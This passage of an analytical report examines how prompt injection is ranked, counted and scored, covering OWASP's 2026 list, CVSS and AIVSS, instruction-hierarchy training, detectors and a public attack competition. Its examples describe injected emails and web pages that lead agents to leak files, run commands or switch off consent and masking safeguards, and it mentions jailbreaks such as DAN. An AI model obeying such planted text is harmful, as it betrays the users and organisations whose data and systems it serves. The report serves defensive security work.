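According to ReversingLabs, a software security company, OWASP's 2026 ranking draws on a much larger collection of 7,714 incident records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms caused by AI. OWASP built classifiers to read the records, and 6,639 (86%) had enough detail to sort. Steve Wilson, who founded the list, said this was the first time in three years that OWASP had enough data to influence the ranking.

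OWASP gave the practitioners' vote three-quarters of the weight and the incident data one-quarter, so that one noisy year of data wouldn't override the judgment of hundreds of practitioners. The data can still move an entry when it differs widely from the vote.

The practitioner vote and the incident data differed most on misinformation. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) reports that practitioners ranked it near the bottom, while the incident data placed it near the top. It rose two places, to seventh. The vote and the data largely agreed on sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency. Invicti describes each, in different passages, as the point of closest agreement, while a Zenity co-founder names excessive agency in OWASP's announcement.

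Prompt injection came first in the vote but would have missed the top ten on incidents alone, so its final first place must be due almost entirely to the vote. Neither ReversingLabs nor Invicti gives the formula, but a weighted average of ranks would probably have produced a different winner. Prompt injection would have scored at best 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5, behind any entry that ranked second on both measures and so scored 2. OWASP may have combined vote totals instead of ranks, or allowed for the low incident count.

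The counts also depend on the classifiers. A similar MIT project uses language models to sort reports from the AI Incident Database. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot that compared eight models with two expert reviewers to test whether models classify incidents as consistently as experts do. The published accounts of OWASP's method mention no such comparison and no error rate.

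### Do practitioners overrate prompt injection?

OWASP says the count is low because "teams fight injection hard", as quoted by Infosecurity Magazine, so fewer clean exploits reach public databases. Invicti reports that OWASP calls this the "defense effect". The explanation is plausible, but the counts can't confirm it, because a strong defence and a small threat would both leave few records. The same reasoning could be used to explain away a low count for any risk that people worry about. Companies also work hard to prevent leaks of private data, yet such incidents are common enough to match the vote.

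The explanation is harder to accept in full because Wilson also told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their injections faster than models are learning to detect them. If so, the count is probably low because of limits in the surrounding software rather than the models' resistance. Many products may have such limits, but some don't. In October 2026 VulnCheck published a CVE record for Vibe-Trading, an agent that had no list of permitted commands and no approval step. Attackers could plant instructions in a web page and make the agent run commands with full administrator rights.

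A low count is also only weak evidence for the rival reading, that practitioners overrate the risk of prompt injection. The victim of an attack like EchoLeak would see nothing unusual, and only the vendor has the logs. Practitioners may also have voted on how much damage a successful attack could do, in which case a count of incidents doesn't contradict them. They may still overrate the risk, since they hear about prompt injection constantly, some of them sell protection against it, and many of the best-known attacks are researchers' demonstrations.

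A third possibility is that the records list prompt injection under other categories. Each of the GitLab Duo leaks fits three or four OWASP entries. A classifier that had to choose one could reasonably file them all under sensitive information disclosure, and a case where an injected agent deletes files could go under excessive agency. Either choice would lower the count for prompt injection.

The ranking depends on the mix of sources as well. CVE records rarely cover false answers, so most of OWASP's misinformation cases presumably came from the harm database. If OWASP had taken more records from that database and fewer from the others, misinformation would have ranked higher still without being any more common. Recording habits like these probably explain a good part of the gap, though nobody has measured how much. Checking whether practitioners are right would require counts of attempted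 and successful injections for similar products with and without defences.

Incident counts can also include cases in which nobody was harmed. *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents*, a public dataset, accepts real attacks, published vulnerabilities, demonstrations by researchers and red-team findings. Its sources include an entry for each test in two red-teaming tools. If the red team published finding A in enough detail for others to reproduce it, the dataset could list it as an incident, although it harmed nobody. Nothing indicates that OWASP used this dataset, but OWASP's records also mix flaws with harms because they come from both vulnerability databases and a harm database.

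### CVE records tagged CWE-1427

A simpler approach is to count the CVE records that cite CWE-1427, the weakness entry for prompt injection. *CWE-1427* from CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, listed 29 in mid-November 2026. An earlier list, GCVE's *CWE-1427*, had 19, the newest from 3 August. vuln.today's *CWE-1427* has only 17, even though it includes a record from November.

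The rise from 19 to 29 records doesn't show that attacks increased by half. At least nine of the 29 appeared between 13 October and 11 November, and VulnCheck published four of those, so one organisation's publishing habits can noticeably change the total. Records can also lag behind disclosure. The Vibe-Trading flaw became public on 29 July, but its CVE record appeared almost three months later.

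All of these totals are too low, partly because flaws in hosted services and companies' in-house assistants often get no CVE record. Many assistants that read private mail and files are hosted or built in-house.

Another reason is that many CVE records cite the weakness in the software that receives the model's output. The 27 injection flaws in the study by Ma and colleagues are filed under code, SQL, command or general injection, so a search for CWE-1427 would miss them unless they carried a second tag. EchoLeak is filed under CWE-74. These labels are correct and often more useful for repairs, but they don't show that a model was involved. Older flaws couldn't be filed under CWE-1427 because it didn't exist yet. CWE's guidance on indirect injection could also keep flaws like finding A out of the count.

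A few records show the opposite. Johnson Controls cites CWE-1427 for an installer vulnerable to "search order hijacking", in which an attacker gets a program to load the wrong file. The record mentions a language model only in the name of the weakness, so the tag looks like a mistake. Spain's INCIBE used the same tag for Millie, a chatbot that users could talk into giving prohibited answers or doing unrelated tasks at its operator's expense. That is close to finding B, which most vendors would not accept as a vulnerability. A count gives Millie the same weight as Vibe-Trading, where a stranger could take over the machine.

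The severity ratings also differ. Of vuln.today's 17 records, 11 are rated high, four medium, two low and none critical, whereas 21 of the 41 flaws that Ma's team identified are rated critical. The most likely explanation is that people filing records tend to cite code injection when a flaw lets an attacker run code, which leaves the milder flaws under prompt injection. Vibe-Trading is an exception, since it is tagged as prompt injection but rated high.

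vuln.today also finds none of its 17 records in the US government's catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited. CISA's assessments of the nine recent records in CIRCL's list agree. Four had a public demonstration, and for the other five CISA recorded neither a demonstration nor an attack. These are therefore counts of flaws that somebody could exploit, with no evidence so far that anybody did.

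### Missing denominators

To measure risk, a count of vulnerabilities has to be divided by a total, such as the number of products that could have the flaw. If 29 records came from 100 products, prompt injection would be widespread, but if they came from 100,000, it would be rare or rarely reported. Nobody publishes the number of products that let a model read untrusted text and call tools. Counts of attempted attacks, people looking for such flaws, and reports that vendors rejected are also missing.

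Without these figures, a comparison between two products can easily mislead. GitLab has several records under CWE-1427, and its own staff found at least two of the flaws. A competitor with no records may have a safer assistant, or it may never have tested its assistant. Comparisons over time have the same problem, because the numbers of AI products, testers and CVE records have been changing along with the number of flaws.

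At least 41 flaws in those 230 components needed a model, and at least seven of them involved the model's choice of tools. The counts also give a red team a list of places to test, from code evaluators to chat windows. The written descriptions are often more informative than the totals. Amazon's Strands Agents Tools, for example, had two safeguards that the model could turn off. One tool asked for human consent before running commands, but an injected prompt could set a parameter that skipped the question. Three months later, Amazon reported that another prompt could switch off the masking of passwords and keys in a different tool from the same package.

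The company that runs the office assistant can collect some of the missing figures for finding A. It can count how many outside emails the assistant reads and how often the assistant then tries to send a file to an unknown address. Some of those attempts will be legitimate, so someone would have to check a sample. This would give a rate for this one assistant, which none of the public counts can provide.

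## How impact on confidentiality and integrity is scored

Severity scores help a company with many findings and few engineers decide what to fix first. Most scores combine how much damage an attack can do with how easily someone can carry it out. In an AI system, both depend heavily on what the surrounding software lets the model access.

### What the model can reach

An injection's impact depends mostly on whose data the model can reach, whose permissions it uses, which actions it can take and whether the user has to click anything. If the email in finding A reached an assistant that could read only public web pages, the injection could succeed every time without exposing any private data.

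Microsoft rates prompt injection by much the same criteria. An injection is critical if it lets an attacker steal another user's data, or perform privileged actions on that user's behalf, without user interaction. It drops one level, to important, if the user has to do something such as click a link. Microsoft rates an attack that extracts another user's input to a model as important if the input is confidential and low if it is general or public.

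Microsoft's *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems*, the post that introduced these categories, called the flaw "command injection" to make clear that adding text to a prompt is a vulnerability only if the text substantially changes what the model does. This is probably why Microsoft's public description of EchoLeak, the Copilot flaw, calls it "Ai command injection". The post assigns higher severity when a manipulated response reaches other users or feeds into decisions about them.

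Whether finding A is rated critical or important depends on whether asking for a summary counts as user interaction. EchoLeak's victims also had to ask Copilot a question, and Microsoft still recorded that attack as needing no interaction. By that precedent, finding A is critical. GitLab's private-issue leak, in which a developer had to click a link, would be rated important.

### The CVSS formula

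The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) turns similar judgments into a number from 0 to 10. FIRST, a non-profit for incident response teams, owns it. Version 4.0 is the newest, but many vulnerability records, including EchoLeak's, still use version 3.1.

A scorer picks a value for each of eight base metrics, and each value has a fixed weight.

| Metric | What it asks | Values and weights |
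|---|---|---|
| Attack vector (AV) | Where can the attacker be? | Network 0.85, adjacent 0.62, local 0.55, physical 0.2 |
| Attack complexity (AC) | Does success depend on conditions the attacker can't control? | Low 0.77, high 0.44 |
| Privileges required (PR) | What rights does the attacker need beforehand? | None 0.85, low 0.62, high 0.27 (0.68 and 0.5 for low and high if scope changes) |
| User interaction (UI) | Must someone other than the attacker take part? | None 0.85, required 0.62 |
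| Scope (S) | Does the harm spread past the flawed component's own security authority? | Unchanged or changed (selects the formula) |
| Confidentiality (C), integrity (I), availability (A) | How much of each is lost? | High 0.56, low 0.22, none 0 |

The scorer then calculates an impact sub-score (ISS), an impact score and an exploitability score, in the order that the security company Sophos describes in *Prioritizing patching*. NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Equations* combines them as follows:

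```
ISS = 1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A)
Impact, scope unchanged = 6.42 × ISS
Impact, scope changed   = 7.52 × (ISS − 0.029) − 3.25 × (ISS − 0.02)^15
Exploitability          = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI
Score, scope unchanged  = Impact + Exploitability
Score, scope changed    = 1.08 × (Impact + Exploitability)
```

The result is capped at 10 and rounded up to the next tenth. If the impact is zero or less, the score is 0, no matter how easy the attack is.

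### Scoring findings A and B

The eight values a scorer chooses make up the flaw's vector. In a cautious vector for finding A, the attacker works over a network, needs no special conditions or account, and relies on the user to ask for a summary. The scope is unchanged, and the company suffers a high loss of confidentiality but no loss of integrity or availability.

If only confidentiality is lost, the ISS is 0.56 and the impact is 6.42 × 0.56 = 3.60. Exploitability is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.62 = 2.84. The sum is 6.43, which rounds up to 6.5.

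Other scorers could reasonably choose differently. Each row of this table keeps the changes in the rows above it.

| Reading of finding A | Impact | Exploitability | Score | Band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the stolen file counts | 3.6 | 2.8 | 6.5 | Medium |
| The email the user never requested is a low loss of integrity | 4.2 | 2.8 | 7.1 | High |
| The scope changes | 4.7 | 2.8 | 8.2 | High |
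| Asking for a summary isn't user interaction | 4.7 | 3.9 | 9.3 | Critical |

The same flaw therefore falls into three severity bands, even though nobody disputes what happened. Scoring an integrity loss seems right, because the assistant sent a message in the user's name without consent. EchoLeak supports treating the summary request as ordinary use. Scope is the hardest choice. The flaw is in the assistant and the file belongs to a separate file store, which suggests that scope changed, but the file store had authorised the assistant to read the file.

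Finding B, the jailbreak, causes no loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability. Its ISS is therefore 0, which makes its CVSS score 0. The score stays 0 however harmful the forbidden text is, because CVSS does not measure that kind of harm.

### Two scores for EchoLeak

Microsoft gave EchoLeak the same values as the last row of the table, which give a score of 9.3. NIST, which runs the US National Vulnerability Database, scored it 7.5. The database record, copied by GCVE, contains both scores.

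NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for Microsoft Corporation as of 07/18/2025* (2025) explains the difference. NIST's analysts left the scope unchanged because they found "No identification of security boundaries being crossed". They also found no effect on integrity, while Microsoft had recorded a low one. Starting from 7.5, changing the scope alone would raise the score to 8.6, adding the low integrity impact alone would raise it to 8.2, and doing both raises it to 9.3.

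The same comparison covers eight metrics for each of 40 Microsoft flaws. NIST and Microsoft agreed on 263 of the 320 values, or 82.2%, but NIST agreed with only one of the 13 scope changes that Microsoft recorded.

NIST's stated reasons suggest that its analysts work largely from what the vendor publishes. They often rate a loss as high because the description lists "no limiting factors", and as none because the description doesn't mention one. Microsoft's description of EchoLeak is one sentence about information disclosure, so an outside analyst had little reason to infer an integrity loss or a crossed boundary. Microsoft knew more about the product, but it also published no explanation of its choices in the record.

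A red team's own sentence about the crossed boundary could therefore decide whether a scorer records a change of scope.

Microsoft's vector also includes temporal metrics, which adjust a score for current circumstances. Microsoft recorded that exploit code was unproven and that an official fix existed. These values lower the score from 9.3 to 8.1, but people usually quote a flaw's base score, which here is 9.3.

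### The GitLab score and other records

GitLab scored its private-issue leak, CVE-2024-3303, at 6.4. It rated the losses of confidentiality and integrity as high, with no loss of availability and no change of scope, according to the record in CIRCL's CWE-1427 list. It also rated the attack's complexity as high. The attack worked over a network, but the attacker needed an account to post the comment, and the victim had to click a link.

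GitLab's flaw has a higher impact score than EchoLeak, at 5.2 against 4.7, but a lower total because its exploitability is only 1.2, against 3.9 for EchoLeak. The impact score is high because the integrity loss is rated high, yet GitLab's description mentions only the theft of a private issue's contents. With no integrity loss, the total would be 4.8. The record gives no reason for the rating, so GitLab may have left something out of the description, or the rating may be a mistake.

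CISA's ratings of a prompt injection flaw in Salesforce's Anypoint Code Builder are also hard to reconcile. The flaw allows code injection, and CISA gave it a CVSS score of 6.5, with low losses of confidentiality and integrity. Yet CISA rated its technical impact as "total" under Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), which uses decision trees to decide how soon to act and produces no number. If the technical impact is total, the low CVSS losses look wrong.

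The lowest score for finding A is also 6.5, although one flaw allows code injection and the other allows file theft. Equal scores can come from quite different vectors, so a report should always print the vector next to the score.

### What CVSS 4.0 changes

CVSS 4.0 removes the scope metric, on which NIST and Microsoft disagreed. Scorers instead rate confidentiality, integrity and availability twice, once for the vulnerable system and once for any subsequent systems that the attack affects. For finding A, they would still have to judge whether the file store is part of the assistant's system or a subsequent one, but the vector would now record which of the two each loss affected.

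The new version also splits user interaction into passive and active. Asking for a summary would probably be passive, because the user is doing normal work and takes no deliberate step with the attacker's material. A new metric, attack requirements, covers conditions in the target's deployment that an attack depends on. The score now comes, with small adjustments, from a table instead of a simple equation. FIRST grouped similar vectors and based the table on experts' rankings of those groups.

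FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* version 4.0 groups its metrics into base, threat, environmental and supplemental. The supplemental group includes a safety metric, but it doesn't alter the score. The metric also wouldn't cover finding B, because it concerns people injured when someone exploits a technical flaw.

Tenable used CVSS 4.0 to score the Windsurf flaw, in which the code editor's model followed instructions in a file name. The score was 4.6, based on low losses on the vulnerable system, none on other systems, and active user interaction. It shouldn't be ranked alongside GitLab's 6.4, because the two CVSS versions have different metrics and OWASP warns that they aren't directly comparable.

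### A test of four scoring systems

Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024), in *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*, asked whether existing scoring systems can be used to distinguish between attacks on language models. They collected 56 attacks, eight from each of seven types, including prompt injection, model extraction and poisoning. Two of the types were jailbreaks, one for attackers who can inspect the model's internals and one for those who can't.

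They scored every attack with CVSS, SSVC, the OWASP Risk Rating and DREAD. DREAD averages five ratings out of ten for damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability. Scoring by hand would have taken experts months or years, so they used three language-model services (GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and Perplexity AI). They averaged the three ratings for each factor and reviewed the models' reasoning themselves.

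Mansour Bahar and Wazan then measured how much the ratings varied, using the coefficient of variation for numerical factors and entropy for categorical ones. They found little variation between attacks and concluded that many of the factors, especially CVSS's fixed categories, are poorly suited to attacks on language models. They recommend more flexible measures designed for these attacks.

The study's design does not firmly support that conclusion. Similar scores could mean that the scoring systems are too coarse to distinguish the attacks, that the attacks are about equally severe, or that three language models give similar answers to similar questions. The study would have needed independent human ratings of the same attacks to tell which explanation is right.

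The researchers also influenced the variation they were measuring. When GPT-4o gave two jailbreaks identical scores, they asked it for distinct ones, and it changed several values. It also listed confidentiality as the only impact of jailbreaks in which the attacker can inspect the model. The researchers asked whether these attacks also target integrity, since they manipulate the model's internal values, and it changed that answer too. These corrections may have been right, but they mean the final ratings partly reflect the researchers' views.

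In a check of the method on nine older CVEs, the models' CVSS vectors exactly matched the official ones for seven. The models may have seen the official scores in training, so these matches are limited evidence of how accurately they scored the 56 attacks, which had no official scores.

Some of the paper's scores also don't match their vectors. Among the 16 jailbreaks, one vector is scored 7.5 in three places and 7.1 in a fourth, and the formula gives 7.5. Three other jailbreaks have printed scores of 7.2, 7.2 and 5.4, but their vectors give 5.8, 5.8 and 3.7. The printed scores may be averages of the models' separate scores. Still, recalculating widens the range for jailbreaks by attackers without access to the model's internals from 5.4–8.2 to 3.7–8.2, so this group varies more than the paper suggests.

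The jailbreak scores also show a disagreement about what CVSS measures. DAN, a well-known jailbreak that a user types into a chatbot, much like finding B, received 6.5 because the raters recorded low losses of confidentiality and integrity. Finding B scores 0 under the traditional definition of integrity. If any manipulated reply counts as an integrity loss, a user who gets a chatbot to swear has damaged the system's integrity, and finding B could score the same as the lowest score for finding A. The traditional definition is better because it gives the two findings different scores.

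The comparison of NIST's and Microsoft's scores is better evidence of how closely informed scorers agree, although it covers Microsoft products in general, not just AI.

### OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System

OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) starts from a CVSS 4.0 score and raises it according to what an agent can do. The AIVSS project announced version 0.8 on 19 March 2026 (Huang, 2026, *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*).

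The scorer rates ten features of the agent as 0, 0.5 or 1:

- whether it acts without human approval
- how powerful its tools are
- whether ordinary language drives its actions
- how much it relies on its surroundings
- how much its behaviour varies
- how hard its decisions are to trace
- whether it keeps memories
- whether it can change identity
- whether it works with other agents
- whether it can modify itself

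The formula then fills part of the gap between the CVSS score and 10:

```
Uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (sum of the ten ratings ÷ 10) × threat multiplier
AIVSS  = (CVSS + Uplift) × mitigation factor
```

The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers are already using the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists and 0.5 if the flaw is only theoretical. The mitigation factor is 1 for weak or no mitigation, 0.83 for partial mitigation and 0.67 for strong mitigation.

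In one of OWASP's examples, an attacker talks to an online assistant over a long period and gradually changes its goal, so that it gives inaccurate results. The CVSS score is 2.1 and the ten ratings add up to 6.5. The uplift is 7.9 × 0.65 × 0.97 = 4.98, which raises the score to 7.1 and moves the flaw from low to high severity. OWASP interprets such a large uplift as a sign that the deployment is the main problem, and recommends restricting the agent's tools, memory and autonomy before patching the flaw.

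That advice is sound, but the example starts from the wrong CVSS score. OWASP counts the attacker's own conversation as active user interaction, but the user interaction metric covers only people other than the attacker. Mansour Bahar and Wazan had to correct Llama for the same mistake. With no user interaction, the flaw would start from a higher CVSS score and need less uplift.

### AI-specific scores or CVSS with context

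OWASP argues for a separate score mainly because an agent can turn one flaw into a chain of actions. It compares a SQL injection flaw in a passive reporting tool with the same technical flaw in an agent that can read the database, interpret the results and email them to a competitor.

CVSS 4.0 can already record much of that difference as losses on subsequent systems, so AIVSS may count it twice. In OWASP's example of tool misuse, the CVSS score is 9.4 partly because the agent is connected to internal development tools. The AIVSS ratings for tools and for other agents then add to the score again for what seem to be the same connections.

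AIVSS also clusters scores near the top. OWASP scores ten examples, one for each of its core risks. Under CVSS, three are critical, three high, three medium and one low, while under AIVSS, seven are critical and three are high. OWASP tells users to treat scores within a band as equivalent, so those seven would tie for first place. The examples are serious, unmitigated risks, and a company's ordinary findings might spread out more. But if most findings are scored as critical, the scores are not much help to two engineers deciding which of fifty to fix first.

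The formula also gives odd results at the low end of the scale. The office assistant might plausibly get a total of 5 from the ten ratings: 1 each for autonomy, language and variable behaviour, and 0.5 each for tools, context, traceability and memory. Finding B has a CVSS score of 0, so its AIVSS score would be 10 × 0.5 × 0.97, or 4.9 after rounding. That is a medium rating for a flaw with no security impact, and every jailbreak of this assistant would get the same rating, whatever the forbidden text contained. The calculation has no step that returns zero when the impact is zero, though OWASP presumably intends it only for real vulnerabilities.

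Even strong mitigation lowers the score by at most 33%, because OWASP believes that some risk from an agent always remains. OWASP calls this limit provisional and plans to adjust it using data from real deployments. For now, a software rule that completely blocked finding A would still leave about two-thirds of its score unless the scorer also changed the CVSS rating.

To add context to a score, CVSS uses environmental metrics. FIRST's *CVSS v3.1 User Guide* separates the base metrics, which describe the flaw itself, from these environmental metrics, which describe one organisation's situation. They include security requirements for confidentiality, integrity and availability, which adjust the score in a way anyone can check. The 6.5 reading of finding A becomes 8.3 at a law firm with a high confidentiality requirement, and 4.7 at a company with a low requirement because nearly all its files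 are public.

Adjusting for context within CVSS still can't raise finding B's score, because its impact is zero and multiplying zero by any requirement gives zero. Barlow (2026), in *Beyond CVSS*, argues for using different methods for different findings. CVSS suits a chatbot that looks up another customer's order without authorisation, since confidentiality is lost, but not a model that produces hateful language on demand, because the severity then depends on the setting. The same words would do far more damage in marketing for a children's book than on an internal page. Barlow recommends that each customer define its own worst cases and rate findings by the type of harm, the audience and the real-world exposure.

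Barlow writes for Intigriti, a bug bounty company that sells help with such tables, and the article gives no data on whether the tables work better. Findings are also hard to compare between companies when customers use their own definitions. But the argument matches Microsoft's practice of assessing content separately.

SecurityWeek reports that CVSS 3.1 introduced an extensions framework, which lets an industry add its own metrics while keeping the official ones. A group of AI vendors could use it to record, for instance, whether an agent acts without approval, and leave the standard score intact for comparison. AIVSS's ten questions would be a good source for such metrics, and they are a useful checklist even for a team that ignores the final AIVSS score. CVSS with its environmental metrics seems the better basis for scoring findings like A, but findings like B need a separate scale for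 content.

### Why success rates don't fit

The red team measured a 24% success rate for finding A, but no CVSS base metric uses success rate as an input, so a rate of 2% or 90% would give the same score.

The impact metrics deliberately exclude how often an attack succeeds. INCIBE's *Measuring the severity of vulnerabilities* explains that scorers should consider only the consequences of a successful attack and assume that the attacker knows the target well, including its default defences. For finding A, scorers therefore rate the loss from the 12 runs in which the file left the company and ignore the other 38.

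Attack complexity is the closest match in version 3.1. Setting it to high would lower finding A's first score from 6.5 to 5.3. But the metric has only two values, so it can't distinguish a 24% success rate from a 2% one. It also concerns the conditions an attack depends on rather than how often the attack works. NIST changed Microsoft's ratings from high to low complexity because it saw no race condition, no secret specific to the target and no need to intercept traffic. An attack that gets a model to follow an email's instructions a quarter of the time involves none of these conditions either.

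GitLab rated the attack complexity of its private-issue leak as high, possibly because the injections worked about one time in three, although its record gives no reason. In version 4.0, the attack requirements metric comes closer to covering unreliability, because it includes cases such as race conditions, where an attacker may have to try several times, but it also has only two values.

A finer scale wouldn't solve the problem. The base metrics are supposed to stay constant over time and between users, but a success rate changes with the model version, the system prompt, the attacker's wording and the number of attempts, so it isn't obvious which rate a score should use.

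Other scoring systems handle an attack's success rate differently, though not much better. DREAD's reproducibility rating could use the success rate directly, but DREAD averages that rating with damage, so a harmless attack that always works can outrank a serious one that sometimes fails. AIVSS gives a higher score to agents whose behaviour varies more, so an attack that works unpredictably could score higher than one that works every time.

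The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that someone will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. GCVE's copy of the EchoLeak record showed about 7% in November 2026, well over a year after Microsoft had fixed the flaw on its own servers. A customer can't use this estimate to work out how often the original email would have worked.

The red team should therefore report the success rate next to the score, along with the number of trials and the test conditions. An entry for finding A could give the CVSS 3.1 vector, the score of 9.3, and "12 successes in 50 runs with one email". The reader can then see how severe a successful attack would be and how often the team achieved one.

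Fixes also affect the two numbers differently. If the company retrains the model and the success rate falls from 24% to 2%, the CVSS score doesn't change, because a successful attack still exposes the same file. If the mail software instead blocks the file, and the assistant has no other way to get it out, the company can set the loss to none in its environmental score, which then falls to 0.

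## Whether the model itself can be relied on to resist

If the model behind the office assistant in finding A never followed a stranger's instructions, the assistant could keep all its permissions without sending the file outside the company. Developers have made their models much harder to manipulate, but the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) doubts that any of them will become fully resistant.

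### The NCSC's argument

David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, starts his December 2025 blog post *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* from the parameterised query, which prevents SQL injection by keeping the user's data separate from the command. He says SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010 and are now rare on websites, after a decade of data leaks and better defaults.

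Language models don't separate instructions from data, since a model only predicts the next token (a short piece of text) from all the text so far. David C concludes that developers may never stop prompt injection as completely as they can stop SQL injection. In his view, detectors, special training and markers around data are all attempts to impose a distinction the technology lacks. He advises developers to limit the damage with ordinary software, and says that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for a language model.

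He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", after Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988). Hardy's deputy was a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The compiler had permission to write to any file in its own directory because it kept usage statistics there. The billing records were in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote them.

Hardy found no faulty line in the code that wrote the output. The compiler had authority from two sources, its own licence and the user who ran it, and it had no way to specify which one it was using. His remedy was the capability, a reference that identifies a file and permits its holder to use it. The compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file, and the user would supply one for the debugging output. A user with no right to the billing file would have no capability for that file to supply.

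This works for a compiler because a programmer knows which line writes statistics and which writes debugging output, and can give each the right authority. In finding A, a single computation takes in the user's request and the stranger's email and produces the call to `send_email`, so there is no separate part to which a developer could give only the stranger's authority. This is probably why David C argues that developers can repair an ordinary confused deputy but not a language model.

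### An observation about current designs

David C doesn't claim to prove his argument. He writes about "current" models, says a complete cure "may never" come, and introduces his claim about deputies with "I'd argue". By contrast, in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, Rajani, Garg and Rezk formally define what it means for a program to be free of such attacks. The NCSC post has no comparable definition or theorem for language models.

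Although a model only predicts tokens, it could in principle learn to ignore instructions from untrusted sources almost every time, by predicting what an assistant that ignores them would write. Model designs may also change. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) mentions work on instructional segment embeddings, which add information about the source of each piece of text to the numbers that represent it inside the model.

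A difficulty that David C doesn't raise also supports his conclusion. A database never needs to execute the text in a customer's name field, but an assistant often has to act on what it reads. If the user says "do what Priya asks in her email", the instructions in the email are the task. Completely separating instructions from data would make that request impossible to carry out, so the model has to judge whose instructions to follow, and it can judge wrongly.

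### Training models to rank instructions

Developers can reply that a learned distinction may be good enough. They train models on an instruction hierarchy, a ranking of sources like the one Damianakis and Psounis summarise, so that the model follows the higher-ranked source when two sources conflict.

According to *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), Wallace and colleagues proposed the first training method of this kind in 2024. They ranked instructions in three levels and generated artificial examples in which instructions from different levels conflicted. For the office assistant, an example might combine a request to summarise the mail with an email containing an instruction to forward a file, and the correct response would be only the summary. Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 to imitate correct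 responses, then used feedback on its own responses to reinforce the good ones. The 2026 paper extends the ranking to five levels and treats violations of the top level as more serious than violations of the bottom level.

StruQ, a related method, uses special tokens to show the model where each piece of text came from. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) cautions that models may ignore these signals unless developers have trained them on the scheme. It also notes that hierarchy training requires access to the model's internals. A company that rents its model from a vendor, as the one in finding A probably does, can't do this training itself.

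OpenAI now automates much of the work. Its *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model trained through self-play to find successful attacks, which OpenAI uses to make its other models more robust. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks, but on 3.77% of indirect ones. The difference matters for finding A because its attack is indirect.

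*Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) calls the instruction hierarchy brittle, citing evaluations from 2024 and 2025 in which models let lower-ranked requests override the system prompt. Newer models may do better.

Training on more attacks doesn't always help either. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) reports an experiment by researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology. They ran two automated attack tools against the same small model. One tool produced 7,132 working attacks and the other 4,282. They retrained a copy of the model on each collection and tested both copies with three unfamiliar attacks. In the worst case, the copy trained on more attacks failed on 19 of 40 tasks, and the other copy failed on 11. The researchers think the larger collection mostly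 repeated the same few attacks in new words. Forty tasks is a small sample, but the pattern appeared in three of their four set-ups.

### Detecting injected text

A detector is a classifier that looks for injected instructions in the text an agent receives. It can remove suspicious text, warn the model or stop the task.

Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, a report on how the company tested the model, describes its detectors, which it calls probes. The probes inspect each tool result before the model acts on it and flag content that looks like an injected instruction. Some products also offer auto mode, which adds a second classifier that blocks potentially dangerous tool calls. That classifier operates where a system-level control would, but its learned judgment can still be wrong.

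Detection can prevent an agent from completing legitimate work. PromptGuard, a detector in the study that Help Net Security reports, discards any email or document it flags. Under one attack, an agent protected by PromptGuard completed the user's real task only 16.19% of the time. If the office assistant's detector discarded every suspicious email, an attacker could keep legitimate messages out of the summary by adding suspicious text to a shared thread. Such a detector would protect confidentiality but reduce availability.

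The same researchers trained agents to check whether each action serves the user's request. One hardened model completed 64.95% of ordinary tasks, compared with 61.86% for the original, so resistance doesn't have to make an agent less useful. Standard injection attacks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average. But attackers with about 250 tries still succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 tasks the researchers had picked as weak spots.

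### A public competition

*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) argues that attackers who adapt to a defence do much better than fixed test sets suggest. Public competitions are one way to test models against people who keep trying.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a three-week competition run by Gray Swan, an AI security company, with the UK AI Security Institute and several model developers. The organisers wrote 41 scenarios for agents that call tools, write code or operate a computer through its screen. Each scenario gave the agent an ordinary task and let the participant control one piece of outside content, such as an email or web page. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and concealed it from the user in its final reply.

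The 464 participants made 271,588 distinct attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 of them (3.2%) succeeded. Success rates per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Opus 4.5 faced about 12,000 attempts, and participants eventually broke it in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the final results. Successes grew roughly in proportion to attempts for every model, so the attackers showed no sign of running out of ideas.

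Participants could see the whole conversation before the attack and knew exactly which action they had to cause. Real attackers seldom have this information, so Dziemian and colleagues treat the rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable an agent is in a single turn. That bound may be too low, because each rate averages attempts by beginners and experts, and a skilled attacker could do better than the average.

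The competition's results support both sides of the argument. Models from the same developer tended to have similar rates, and general capability explained little of the variation, so training against injection probably works. But the attacks that had broken Opus 4.5 also worked 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, which suggests a shared weakness. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that developers also need defences outside the model.

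### Results in the 2026 system cards

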